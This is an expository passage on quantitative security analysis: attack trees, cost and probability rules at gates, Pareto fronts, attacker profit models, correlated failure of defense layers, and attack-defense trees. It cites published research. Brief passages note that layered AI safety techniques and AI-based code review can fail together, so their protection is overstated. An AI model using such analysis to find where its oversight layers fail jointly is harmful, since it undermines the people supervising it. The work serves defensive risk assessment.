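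This kind of simulation accounts for uncertainty about the leaves but not about common causes missing from the tree. Vesely and colleagues therefore warn that the calculated probability may be far below the true one when every minimal cut set has two or more leaves. If dependencies are strong, they consider the calculated probabilities useful for comparing designs but not as absolute values. Their warning applies to every layered defense, because each of its minimal cut sets has at least two leaves.

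## Calculating an attack tree when the attacker picks the route

Because an attacker can choose among the routes, analysts usually use an attack tree to find the one he would prefer. An attacker with little money will want the cheapest route, while one who expects to get only one try will want the route most likely to work. For each criterion, the analyst needs a different attribute on the leaves and different rules for calculating its value further up the tree.

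### Rules for the gates

Mauw and Oostdijk generalized these rules in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005). An attribute has a set of possible values, an operation for combining alternatives at an OR gate, and one for combining steps at an AND gate. For cost, an OR gate takes the minimum of its inputs, since the attacker can choose the cheapest, and an AND gate takes the sum, since he must pay for every step. For probability, an OR gate takes the maximum and an AND gate takes the product, provided the steps succeed or fail independently.

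Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list the operations for several common attributes:

| Attribute | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest route | minimum | sum |
| Probability of the likeliest route | maximum | product |
| Time of the fastest route, steps in sequence | minimum | sum |
| Time of the fastest route, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum |
| Skill needed for the easiest route | minimum | maximum |
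| Damage from the most harmful route | maximum | sum |

The AND gate takes the maximum for skill because an attacker working alone must be good enough for the hardest step.

Mauw and Oostdijk require that the order and grouping of a gate's inputs make no difference, and that the AND operation distribute over the OR operation. For cost, the second requirement is that

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

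Suppose a burglar must get over a fence (x) and then force either a door (y) or a window (z). He can add the cost of the fence to the cheaper of the door and the window, or he can compare the total costs of the two routes, and the lowest cost is the same either way. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that, under these conditions, redrawing the tree by their rules, for example as a plain list of routes, does not change the value at the top. The analyst can therefore work up from the leaves without listing the routes, at least if no leaf appears more than once.

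Some attributes that look sensible fail this test. Mauw and Oostdijk's example is the cost of defending against every attack. To stop one route, the defender needs to block only its cheapest leaf, so an AND gate takes the minimum. To stop several routes, he must pay to block each one, so an OR gate takes the sum. Suppose it costs $3,000 to block the fence and $2,000 each to block the door and the window. If the fence appears once in the tree, the result in thousands of dollars is min(3, 2 + 2) = 3. If the analyst lists the two routes separately, the result is min(3, 2) + min(3, 2) = 4. The right answer is 3, because blocking the fence stops both routes.

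The fault-tree formula for an OR gate, p + q − pq, also fails the test, which is why calculating gate by gate gave a slightly wrong answer for the records store when the export filter appeared twice.

Taking the maximum avoids this problem but only gives the chance of success for an attacker who picks one route. Kordy and colleagues describe a 2005 proposal in which Yager distinguishes an attacker who tries every option until one succeeds from one who picks the likeliest option. Yager thought the first kind unrealistic in most situations. The difference in probability is small for the records store, where an attacker who picks the better route succeeds with probability 0.002 and one who tries to get the records both ways before exporting them succeeds with probability 0.00248. It would be large with many good alternatives. With ten independent routes that each succeed with probability 0.05,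 trying them all instead of one raises the attacker's chance from 5 to 40 percent.

### The cheapest route and the likeliest route

The two routes through the records store have these values:

| Route | Cost (thousands of dollars) | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| A: login, authorization, export | 10 + 15 + 10 = 35 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 |
| B: backup, export | 40 + 10 = 50 | 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 |

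Route A is cheaper, but route B is four times as likely to succeed. An analyst who carries cost and probability up the tree separately gets a minimum cost of $35,000 and a maximum success probability of 0.002. Each number is correct, but they belong to different routes, so reporting them together would make the store look weaker than it is.

A Pareto front keeps the two attributes together. It contains every route that no other route beats, where one route beats another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) gives an example with three attacks. The first takes 2 units of time and costs 3, the second takes 1 and costs 3, and the third takes 2 and costs 1. The first is not on the front because the second is faster at the same cost. The second and third are both on the front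 because the second is faster and the third is cheaper.

Both routes through the records store are on the front. An attacker with $40,000 can afford only route A, while one with $50,000 can quadruple his chance of success by spending $15,000 more. Another route that cost $60,000 and succeeded with probability 0.001 would not be on the front, because route B is cheaper and more likely to succeed. The defender should still keep a record of that route, because if he made the backups impossible to steal, it would be the remaining route most likely to succeed.

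The analyst can calculate the front gate by gate by carrying a set of (cost, probability) pairs up the tree. At an OR gate, he pools the pairs from all the inputs. At an AND gate, he combines every pair from one input with every pair from the other, adding the costs and multiplying the probabilities. After each gate, he drops any pair that another pair beats. In the records store with a single export filter, the ways to obtain the records have the pairs (25, 0.01) and (40, 0.04). Combining each with the filter's (10, 0.05) gives (35, 0.0005) and (50, 0.002) for the two routes.

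The front can become too long to be useful. If an attack had twenty stages, each with a cheap option and a more expensive one that is likelier to succeed, the front could contain more than a million routes. The calculation is also harder for trees in which several leaves represent the same action. Fila and Widel (2019) developed a general method for analyzing several attributes at once and worked out when it applies to such trees.

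### Steps that must happen in order

The order of the steps matters most for the time attribute. Many attacks mix parallel steps with steps that must wait for others, so researchers have added a sequential AND gate to attack trees. Its inputs must succeed from left to right, each finishing before the next begins.

Budde and Stoelinga illustrate this calculation with a pickpocket who must walk up to the victim, which takes 15 units of time. He can succeed through quick fingers, which take 3 units, or through luck, if a traffic accident happens once he is in position, which takes 1 unit. The quick-fingers route has an ordinary AND gate, so it takes max(15, 3) = 15 units. The lucky route has a sequential AND gate, so it takes 15 + 1 = 16 units. The OR gate above them selects the minimum, 15.

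Both routes through the records store are sequences, because an attacker can't export records he hasn't reached. Treating their AND gates as sequential would change the times but not the costs or probabilities.

Sequential gates also create a theoretical problem because an extra step can turn a successful attack into a failure, which never happens in a static tree. Suppose step a must come before b or c. An attacker who does a and then b succeeds, but if he has already done c, a strict reading of the gate counts the attack as a failure because c came before a. Budde and Stoelinga avoid this by restricting which sequences count as attacks and excluding trees whose orders conflict, such as one that requires a before b and b before a. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues later gave a definition that covers every tree, but under it the minimal attacks no longer determine all the successful ones.

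### Leaves shared between branches

The burglar alarms with a common power supply show what can go wrong with costs when a leaf has two parents. Their tree is

AND(OR(x, y), OR(y, z))

Suppose a burglar can disable the first alarm's sensor (x) for $3,000, the second alarm's sensor (z) for $3,000, or the power supply (y) for $4,000. Working gate by gate in thousands of dollars gives

min(3, 4) + min(4, 3) = 3 + 3 = 6

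But cutting the power disables both alarms for $4,000, which is the true minimum. The calculation gives a higher figure because it treats each OR gate separately, and at each one attacking the sensor is cheaper than cutting the power.

For cost, this error always makes the defense look stronger than it is. The gate-by-gate total is always enough to pay for some complete attack, so the cheapest attack can't cost more than that. The gate-by-gate probability for the same alarms also made the defense look stronger than it is.

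Whether 6 is an error depends on what the leaf means. Mauw and Oostdijk treat an attack as a collection in which the same step can appear more than once. If the burglar had to cut the power separately for each alarm, cutting it twice would cost $8,000, and disabling the sensors for $6,000 would indeed be cheapest. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *ATM*, distinguish three definitions in the literature:

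- The analyst works gate by gate, which assumes that the attacker repeats a shared step for every parent. This is fast but can't represent one action with several consequences.
- The analyst builds a set of attacks from the leaves up and counts each step once per attack. The set can include attacks with unnecessary steps, which can distort the result, and the work grows exponentially with the number of shared leaves.
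- The analyst calculates the value from the minimal attacks only, which are the routes. The usual method is a binary decision diagram.

An analyst therefore needs to know which definition his software uses before he relies on its results for a tree with shared leaves.

Gate-by-gate calculation still works for some attributes when branches share leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that it gives the correct result if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged and extra steps never improve an attack. Skill and parallel time meet both conditions. For example, an attacker skilled enough to cut the power once needs no more skill to do it again. Cost fails the first condition because counting a step twice doubles its cost. Even so, the export filter in the records store causes no error in the cheapest cost, because its two branches meet at an OR gate and no route contains it twice.

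For other attributes, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues turn the tree into a binary decision diagram and start from the last question, as in a fault-tree calculation, but with the attribute's own operations. For cost, the rule at each question is

cost = min(cost after "no", leaf's cost + cost after "yes")

A branch that ends in success has cost 0, and one that ends in failure has infinite cost. For the two alarms, the questions could be whether the burglar cuts the power, disables the first sensor and disables the second sensor. Working backward:

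1. At the second sensor, "no" leads to failure and "yes" costs 3, so the value is 3.
2. At the first sensor, "no" again leads to failure and "yes" costs 3 + 3, so the value is 6.
3. At the power supply, "no" leaves a cost of 6 and "yes" costs 4, so the value is 4.

Replacing the minimum with a maximum and the sum with a product gives the probability of the most likely route. The method in this form can't reliably calculate maximum damage, because a path through the diagram may include steps the goal does not require, and these can add damage.

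An analyst can use the same diagram to find any number of the cheapest attacks. If each "yes" branch has a length equal to the leaf's cost and each "no" branch has length zero, every successful attack is a path whose length is the attack's cost, and the analyst can rank the attacks with a standard shortest-path algorithm. For the two alarms, the cheapest attack costs $4,000 and the next costs $6,000, so making the power supply impossible to cut would raise the burglar's minimum cost by only $2,000.

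The calculation time depends greatly on whether branches share leaves. If they don't, the gate-by-gate method visits each node once, so doubling the size of the tree roughly doubles the work. Budde and Stoelinga prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches share leaves, even if the tree has only AND and OR gates. No known algorithm is therefore fast on every such tree, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

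The proof turns a hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, into an attack tree. One way to do this is to give each variable two leaves, "true" and "false". The top AND gate requires at least one leaf for each variable and, for each clause, at least one leaf that satisfies it. With n variables, an attack with only n leaves must choose exactly one value for each variable. Such an attack exists only if those values make the formula true, so a fast way to find the smallest attack would also solve the logic problem quickly.

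Real trees may be much easier than the worst case. The size of a decision diagram depends on the order of its questions. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but programs have rules of thumb for finding a good one. Budde and Stoelinga point out that researchers had mostly shown earlier algorithms on small examples, so it was unclear how well those algorithms would handle large trees. Trees with both shared leaves and sequential gates are harder still, because a decision diagram ignores the order of the attacker's steps. Budde and Stoelinga leave an efficient method for these trees as an open problem, as do Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues.

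### When an attack pays

The cheapest route may still cost more than the records are worth to the attacker. In 2006 Ahto Buldas and four colleagues proposed a model in which the attacker attacks only if he expects to profit. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (2008), give its formula for the expected profit as

profit = p·G − C − p·F₁ − (1 − p)·F₀

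Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, G is the value of the prize, C is the cost, F₁ is the expected penalty after a successful attack, and F₀ is the expected penalty after a failed one. At an OR gate, the attacker chooses the more profitable input. At an AND gate, the costs add and the probabilities multiply. The penalties combine so that the expected expenses also add.

If there are no penalties, route A through the records store has an expected profit of 0.0005G − 35 and route B has 0.002G − 50, in thousands of dollars. Route B is profitable only if the prize exceeds $25 million, and route A only if it exceeds $70 million. Route A has the higher expected profit only for prizes below $10 million, where both routes lose money. So although route A is on the Pareto front, an attacker maximizing expected profit would take it only if he could not afford route B.

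Penalties can matter more than costs when most attempts fail. If a failed attempt on route B brought an expected penalty of $100,000, the prize would have to exceed about $75 million, three times as much as before. The defender could raise the expected penalty by catching more intruders, without lowering any pass probability.

These thresholds assume that the attacker is motivated by profit and indifferent to risk. As Kordy and colleagues explain, the model treats an attack as unlikely if it costs more than it brings in, and assumes that a rational attacker always takes the most profitable route. That leaves out attackers who want revenge or have a political aim, unless the analyst can put a price on those motives. An attacker who is indifferent to risk would spend $50,000 on a one-in-500 chance of a prize just above $25 million. A criminal group that attacks hundreds of targets might accept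 those odds, but a burglar with only $50,000 probably would not.

The calculation also requires that the attacker know the costs and probabilities, and that the analyst know what the prize is worth to the attacker. An attacker who didn't know about the backups would see only route A and stay away unless the prize exceeded $70 million. One who wrongly believed that route B works one time in a hundred would attack for anything over $5 million. Such attackers would lose money on average, but some would still get the records.

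Even if the attacker is rational and well informed, the 2006 rules can miscalculate his profit. Jürgenson and Willemson, the second of whom had helped to devise them, found three faults:

- The rules credit the attacker with the whole prize at every OR gate, even for a step that is worth nothing by itself.
- They make him choose exactly one alternative, although trying several may pay better.
- They can give different results for equivalent trees. In one example, the profit is 8,000 if the tree is "A, or else B and C" but 6,100 if it is "A or B, and also A or C". (The paper prints A's success probability as 0.1, but these results follow only from 0.9.) The lower figure comes from making the attacker pay for A, and succeed at it, twice.

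They corrected these faults by calculating the expected profit for every set of steps that could achieve the goal, including sets with more steps than the goal requires. In their example, the attacker needs C and either A or B. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and has expected expenses of 1,100, and the prize is 10,000. Attempting A and C gives an expected profit of 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. Attempting all three raises the probability of success to 0.768 and the expected profit to 4,380.

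For the records store, this adds the option of trying to get the records both ways, which costs $75,000 and succeeds with probability 0.00248. The expected profits, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Prize | Route A | Route B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −30 | −30 | −50.2 |
| $25 million | −22.5 | 0 | −13 |
| $60 million | −5 | 70 | 73.8 |
| $100 million | 15 | 150 | 173 |

Above about $52 million, trying both ways is most profitable for the attacker. The attacker's probability of success is then the same as in the fault-tree calculation, so taking the maximum at the OR gate would underestimate it.

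Jürgenson and Willemson prove that the exact method never gives a lower profit than the 2006 rules. Any attack that is profitable under the 2006 rules is therefore profitable under the exact method, but a profitable attack may exist even when the 2006 rules show none. A defender who wants to rule one out needs the exact method, which is slow because the number of sets can double with each new leaf. Jürgenson and Willemson saved some time by skipping sets that contain only part of what an AND gate needs, since the attacker gains nothing from the unfinished part. They timed the method on 500 random trees and concluded that it was impractical for trees with many more than 20 leaves. If each leaf doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more leaves.

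In the same tests, the 2006 rules gave the best set of steps for only 17.4 percent of the trees. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for real systems. The random prizes averaged about 500,000 and the expected expenses of a step about 1,000, so trying many alternatives was nearly always worthwhile. Where prizes are smaller relative to expenses, a single route will more often be best. According to Kordy and colleagues, Jürgenson and Willemson later proposed a faster approximate method, and Buldas and Mägi used the original model to evaluate two electronic voting systems, one in Estonia and one in the United States.

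The exact method still assumes that the attacker commits to every step in advance. Jürgenson and Willemson acknowledge that a real attacker may give up once an essential step has failed, and Kordy and colleagues describe a later version of the model that puts the steps in order. Letting the attacker stop after a failure can greatly reduce the expected cost of an attack. Suppose the attacker of the records store pays for each step only when he reaches it. On route A, he always pays $10,000 for the login check, but he pays for the authorization check only one time in ten and for the export filter only one time in a hundred. His expected cost is $10,000 + 0.1 × $15,000 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $11,600 instead of $35,000, and the break-even prize for route A falls from $70 million to $23.2 million. Route B has its most expensive step first, so its expected cost falls only to $40,400 and its break-even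 prize to $20.2 million.

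## Why multiplying layer probabilities overstates protection

Every route probability for the records store is a product of pass probabilities, which shrinks quickly as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten AI safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent, but with probability 0.1 if each technique fails exactly when the others do. In the second case, nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

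Even if the records store's layers were independent, an analyst could still underestimate the danger by averaging over routes, counting only one attempt, overlooking a weakness an attacker can reuse, or measuring a layer on the wrong traffic.

### Averages and single attempts

Suppose 90 percent of ordinary bad requests to the records store take route A and 10 percent take route B. Their mean probability of success is

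0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00065

An attacker who picks route B succeeds with probability 0.002, about three times the mean. The mean is a good forecast for ordinary requests as long as the mix of routes stays the same, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Judging defenses by the mean can also favor the wrong improvement, because closing route A completely would lower the mean to 0.0002 without hindering anyone who uses route B.

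Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, raise the same issue for intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for hostile activity. They recommend measuring these systems separately for each category of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks. They also found that the few published tests often gave only averages.

Even the figure of 0.002 is for a single attempt. If an attacker makes 200 independent attempts on route B, the probability that at least one succeeds is

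1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

At $50,000 each, 200 attempts would cost $10 million, which would deter most thieves. Cost doesn't deter attackers when software can repeat an attack almost for free.

The result also depends on how the attempts are related. If whatever stopped the first attempt would stop every repetition, the probability of success after 200 attempts is still 0.002. If exactly one of 500 equally likely approaches works and the attacker never tries the same one twice, the probability is 200/500 = 0.4.

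The attacker may not have to start again after each failure. He can keep a backup copy while he looks for a way past the export filter. If attempts are independent, he needs an average of 1/0.04 = 25 attempts to obtain a copy and 1/0.05 = 20 to export it, or 45 in total. If he lost his copy after every failure at the filter, he would need an average of 500 attempts on the backups alone. Multiplying the two pass probabilities gives the chance of beating both layers in one run, which may matter little if the attacker can beat them one at a time. The defender can remove this advantage by treating a blocked export as an alarm and recovering the copy before the next attempt.

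### Reusable weaknesses and unrepresentative tests

Suppose the attacker discovers that the export filter ignores a certain file format. His bypass now works every time, so route B's probability rises from 0.002 to 0.04 and route A's from 0.0005 to 0.01. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish novel intrusions from later ones because intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until somebody fixes it. They suggest the average time to the first successful intrusion as one measure, but a defender also needs to know how quickly he could close the hole afterward.

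A pass probability of 0.05 could mean that the filter has a 5 percent chance of missing each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts, or that there is a 5 percent chance it has a permanent flaw this attacker can use every time. Either way, a first attempt on route B succeeds with probability 0.002, and 200 attempts produce an average of 0.4 thefts. With random misses, the probability of at least one theft is 0.33. With a possible permanent flaw, it is only about 0.05, but if the flaw exists, the attacker succeeds eight times on average.

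Software flaws are often permanent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. In ordinary use, such an input arrives at random, but an attacker can send it at any time.

The 0.05 could also be wrong for an attacker from the start. Suppose the organization measures the filter on files that employees send out by accident. The filter catches all the ordinary documents, which make up 95 percent of these files, and misses all the encrypted archives, which make up the other 5 percent. The measured pass probability of 0.05 is therefore accurate for accidents. But a thief can encrypt the records before sending them, so his pass probability is 1, and route B succeeds with probability 0.04 on the first attempt. Testing the filter on more accidental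 sends would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate for accidents more precise.

Littlewood and colleagues state as a general rule that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that tests predict it only if they select inputs the way actual use does. In *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues go further, saying historical data has little value in security because hackers keep changing their targets and strategies. That is probably too pessimistic for opportunistic attackers, many of whom reuse old tricks, but a layer's record against those tricks is weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who designs an input to get past it.

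### Bounds on joint failure

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of defense in depth, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". The word "independent" is easy to misuse. Littlewood and Strigini observe that early writers on fault-tolerant software spoke of independent teams building independent versions of a program, hoping the versions would fail independently. Of these three uses, only independent failure has a formal definition, and having independent teams and versions does not guarantee it.

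Two layers fail independently if knowing that an attempt has passed one does not change the probability that it passes the other. If the analyst knows only their separate pass probabilities, a and b, then all he can conclude is that

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds, which *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025) describes as the best possible when nothing else is known. The upper bound holds because any attempt that passes both layers must also pass the stricter one.

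Suppose 1,000 attempts meet two layers, each of which would let 100 through on its own. If the layers are independent, about 10 attempts would pass both, a joint probability of 0.01. But the joint probability would be 0.1 if the same 100 attempts would pass both layers, and zero if no attempt would. The individual pass probabilities therefore guarantee only that the joint probability is at most 0.1, which is the same limit that one layer provides.

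With more layers, the upper bound is still the smallest pass probability. For the records store, the bounds are much higher than the products:

| | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Route B | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Either route | 0.00248 | 0.05 |

Every theft must get past the export filter, so the upper bound for the whole store is the filter's pass probability. Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 how to use linear programming to find bounds for trees with any combination of AND and OR gates.

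When pass probabilities are small, the product that assumes independence lies near the bottom of the possible range for the joint probability. For two layers at 0.1, dependence could lower the joint probability by at most 0.01 but raise it by as much as 0.09. The gap between the product and the upper bound widens with each added layer, because the product keeps falling while the bound stays the same. The true probability may be far below the upper bound, so the bound is not an estimate. But choosing a convenient value in the middle of the range would repeat the Reactor Safety Study's mistake with the control rods.

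### Why separate layers fail together

Layers that share a component can fail together when it does, and the beta-factor model is one way to allow for this. But layers can also be dependent when they have no components in common, simply because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for two layers:

P(both fail) = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ is the probability that the first layer fails to stop a particular attack, and Q₁ is the average of θ₁ over the attacks that might come. θ₂ and Q₂ are the same quantities for the second layer. The covariance, cov(θ₁, θ₂), is positive if attacks that tend to beat one layer also tend to beat the other, and negative if they tend not to. The formula assumes the layers fail independently against any one attack, so the covariance comes entirely from differences between attacks.

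For the records store, suppose nine out of ten intruders are amateurs and the tenth is an expert. The following pass probabilities are invented, but they average out to the store's usual values:

| | Share of intruders | Login check | Authorization check | Export filter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| Experts | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.0968 |
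| Average | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0097 |

The average probability of passing both the login and authorization checks is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325. Multiplying the separate averages gives 0.01, and the difference of 0.0225 is the covariance. With the export filter included, route A succeeds with probability 0.0097, about nineteen times the 0.0005 obtained by multiplying the averages. Nearly all successful intruders are experts, who get through almost one time in ten.

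Similar dependence can arise between programs whose developers never meet. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model by Eckhardt and Lee (1985) in which some inputs are harder than others for any programmer to handle correctly. In their numerical example, a randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the model gives 0.0037, 110 times higher. A second program is still worth having, but it prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

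John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They ran 27 versions of the same program on a million test cases each. Simultaneous failures were more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, though some groups were less reliable than some single versions. The experiment concerned accidental faults, whereas an attacker would have a reason to search for inputs on which several versions fail.

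*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a similar concern about software that AI models write, defend and test. If all three stages rely on the same model, the first may introduce a flaw that neither of the others can detect. The paper also cites a finding that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so using a different model at each stage may help less than expected.

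The dependence between the same layers varies with the threat, so a single figure for it would not cover every threat. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers of the internet's Domain Name System, which computers use to find the addresses behind website names. The system was designed to keep working as long as one server survived. Fires and hardware faults at distant sites are nearly independent, so they are extremely unlikely to disable all 13 servers together. An attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. But if he finds a back door that all the servers share, breaking into the other 12 takes little extra work.

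Dependence can also help the defender. Suppose half of all intruders pass the login check with probability 0.18 and the authorization check with probability 0.02, and the other half have the reverse. Each check still has an average pass probability of 0.1. If the checks are independent for each kind of intruder, any intruder passes both with probability 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0036, about a third of the 0.01 obtained by multiplying the averages. Without that independence, the probability of passing both is still at most 0.02, compared with an upper bound of 0.1 from the averages alone. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise against automatically buying the two intrusion detection systems that perform best separately. A worse system may be the better second choice if it catches what the first one misses.

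### Why the fault tree can give the higher number

An example from Budde and colleagues seems to suggest that fault trees are already cautious enough. They calculate the same small tree under both sets of rules and get 0.35 for the attack tree but 0.455 for the fault tree. An AND gate that joins a leaf of 0.7 to an OR gate with leaves of 0.5 and 0.3 reproduces both results:

- Attack tree: 0.7 × max(0.5, 0.3) = 0.35
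- Fault tree: 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455

The attack tree gives the lower number because its attacker commits to one option. By choosing the 0.5 option, he gives up the 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 chance that it would fail and the 0.3 option would work, which is the difference between 0.65 and 0.5. If he could try both, the attack tree would also give 0.455.

Layered defenses therefore look too strong because of the leaf values and the AND gate, which are the same in both calculations, and not because of the fault tree's OR rule. If the attacker can raise his chance on the 0.5 option to 0.9 by choosing his input, even the attack tree gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 instead of 0.35. If the leaf values are right but every attempt that succeeds with the 0.5 option would also pass the 0.7 layer, the attack tree should give 0.5.

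Positive dependence has the opposite effect at an OR gate. If the 0.3 option works only when the 0.5 option does, the fault tree's value for the gate should be 0.5, not the 0.65 obtained by assuming independence. When inputs tend to occur together, assuming independence overestimates the probability at OR gates and underestimates it at AND gates. The underestimate usually matters more because a layered defense relies on its AND gates.

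### When multiplication is justified

Multiplication is always correct if each pass probability after the first is conditional on the same attacker having already beaten the earlier layers in the same attempt. For route A, with L, Z and E again standing for the login, authorization and export leaves, the formula is

P(L and Z and E) = P(L) × P(Z | L) × P(E | L and Z)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula reduces to the simple product when success at one layer is no evidence about success at the next. For example, an attacker who correctly guesses one randomly generated key is no closer to guessing another. But if he found the first key in a notebook, the same notebook may also contain the second.

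The mix of amateurs and experts shows why the conditional values can be so much higher. The login check stops most amateurs, so 55 percent of the intruders who pass it are experts. Their average chance at the authorization check is

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.325

By the time intruders reach the export filter, 93 percent are experts, and their average chance of passing it is 0.299. The conditional product is

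0.1 × 0.325 × 0.299 ≈ 0.0097

This matches the average in the table. The early layers work as intended, but they remove the easy cases, so the later layers receive mostly hard ones.

An analyst who knows the type of attacker can multiply the pass probabilities for that type. An expert gets through with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.32 = 0.097. According to Littlewood and Strigini, multiplying within one type of attack is justified if at least one of the two layers is equally effective against every attack of that type. A defender who expects the attacker to choose the type of attack should plan for the highest resulting probability rather than the average.

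In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) report the argument that an attack is very unlikely to succeed if an attack step leads to the top event only in combination with several improbable, independent events. They reply that this is true of any event, not just an attack. The argument may also fail once the attacker can see which events have already happened, as when a thief waits for a filter outage.

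Conditional pass probabilities are harder to measure than separate ones. If the organization gave randomly chosen testers a valid password and asked them to defeat the authorization check, it would measure 0.1, not 0.325, because the testers would not have had to get past the login check themselves. To measure the conditional probabilities, the organization has to follow the same intruders from layer to layer. Of 1,000 attempts, about 100 would reach the authorization check, 32 would reach the export filter and 10 would get past it, so even a large test may leave the last layer's conditional probability very uncertain.

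If a conditional value is missing, the analyst can set it to 1, which assumes that the layer stops no one who reaches it. If the first two values are known but the filter has not been tested against intruders who reach it, route A's probability is at most 0.1 × 0.325 = 0.0325. This bound is more than three times the true average in this example, but it is safe to use and lower than the 0.05 bound from the separate pass probabilities.

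## Adding countermeasures with attack-defense trees

An attack tree represents a defense only through the attacker's step of getting past it. If the records store adds a one-time code to its login check, the analyst has to change the login leaf's cost or probability by hand. An attack-defense tree has separate nodes for the defender's measures, so the analyst can compare the store with and without the code and show how an attacker might get around the code.

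### Countermeasures and counterattacks

In *Attack–defense trees* (2014), Kordy, Mauw and colleagues fully define a method they first presented in 2010. Every node is either an attack node or a defense node. Children of the same kind break a node down through an AND or OR gate, as in an attack tree. A node can also have one child of the opposite kind, which counters it. One is enough because that child can combine several alternative countermeasures through an OR gate. An attack node that counters a defense node is a counterattack, which the defender can also counter.

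Their example is a company that hosts other people's data and protects access with passwords. An attacker responds by trying names and dictionary words, so the company requires strong passwords. Employees write these on sticky notes or reuse them on less secure systems, where the attacker can steal them. The company also hires a guard to watch the building. But the guard has keys to every room, so the attacker can bribe him, overpower him or steal his keys. The company installs cameras to prevent this. A countermeasure can therefore give the attacker new options as well as remove old ones.

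### How values pass through a countered node

An attack with a countermeasure succeeds if the attacker completes it and the countermeasure fails to stop him. With A for the attack, D for the countermeasure and C for a counterattack, the condition is

A and not (D and not C)

This is the same as "A, and either no D or else C": the defense is missing, or the attacker defeats it.

To find the attacker's minimum cost, the analyst gives each defense node the cost of defeating it, not the price the defender pays for it. A defense with no counterattack has infinite cost. The rules are:

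| Node | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Attack, OR gate | minimum |
| Attack, AND gate | sum |
| Defense, OR gate | sum |
| Defense, AND gate | minimum |
| Attack with a countermeasure | sum |
| Countermeasure with a counterattack | minimum |

The defender's gates reverse the attacker's rules. If either of two defenses is enough to stop the attack, the attacker must defeat both, but if a defense needs two parts to work, the attacker only has to defeat the cheaper one. In an example from Kordy and colleagues, an attack has two steps that cost 5 and 7, and a counterattack costing 6 defeats the countermeasure against it. The attack's total cost is 5 + 7 + min(∞, 6) = 18.

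The same logic applies to probabilities. Suppose the one-time code would stop 90 percent of the attempts that now pass the store's login check, but a caller can talk an employee into reading out the code one time in five. If the call's success is independent of the other events, the probability of passing the login leaf falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.028.

Schweitzer (2013), in *Attack–Defense Trees*, shows that with yes-or-no values these trees are no harder to compute than attack trees, even though they contain a "not" and the methods for static trees rely on there being none. The analyst can treat "the defender has not installed D" as a separate leaf, and an extra step by the attacker still never undoes an attack.

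The 2014 definition does not allow a node to have two parents, so the analyst has to draw the records store's export filter twice or put it directly under an AND gate at the top.

### The equivalent game

*Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2010) proves that any attack-defense tree with yes-or-no values can be converted into a game in which two players take turns until one wins and the other loses. Any such game can also be converted into a tree. Neither conversion changes who can win, meaning which player has a fixed set of actions that succeeds whatever the other player does.

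To turn a tree into a game, they replace its parts with choices:

- An attacker's OR gate becomes a choice for the attacker.
- An attacker's AND gate becomes a choice for the defender. The attacker can complete every step exactly when the defender cannot pick a step at which he would fail.
- A countermeasure to an attack becomes the defender's choice between using it and letting the attack go ahead.

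The same rules apply to the defender's nodes with the roles swapped.

The attacker wins the records store's game if there are no countermeasures. The defender wins if the export filter has a countermeasure that nobody can defeat. If a counterattack exists, the attacker wins, whether the counterattack costs $10 or $10 million. The game can therefore identify unbeatable defenses, but it can't rank the others.

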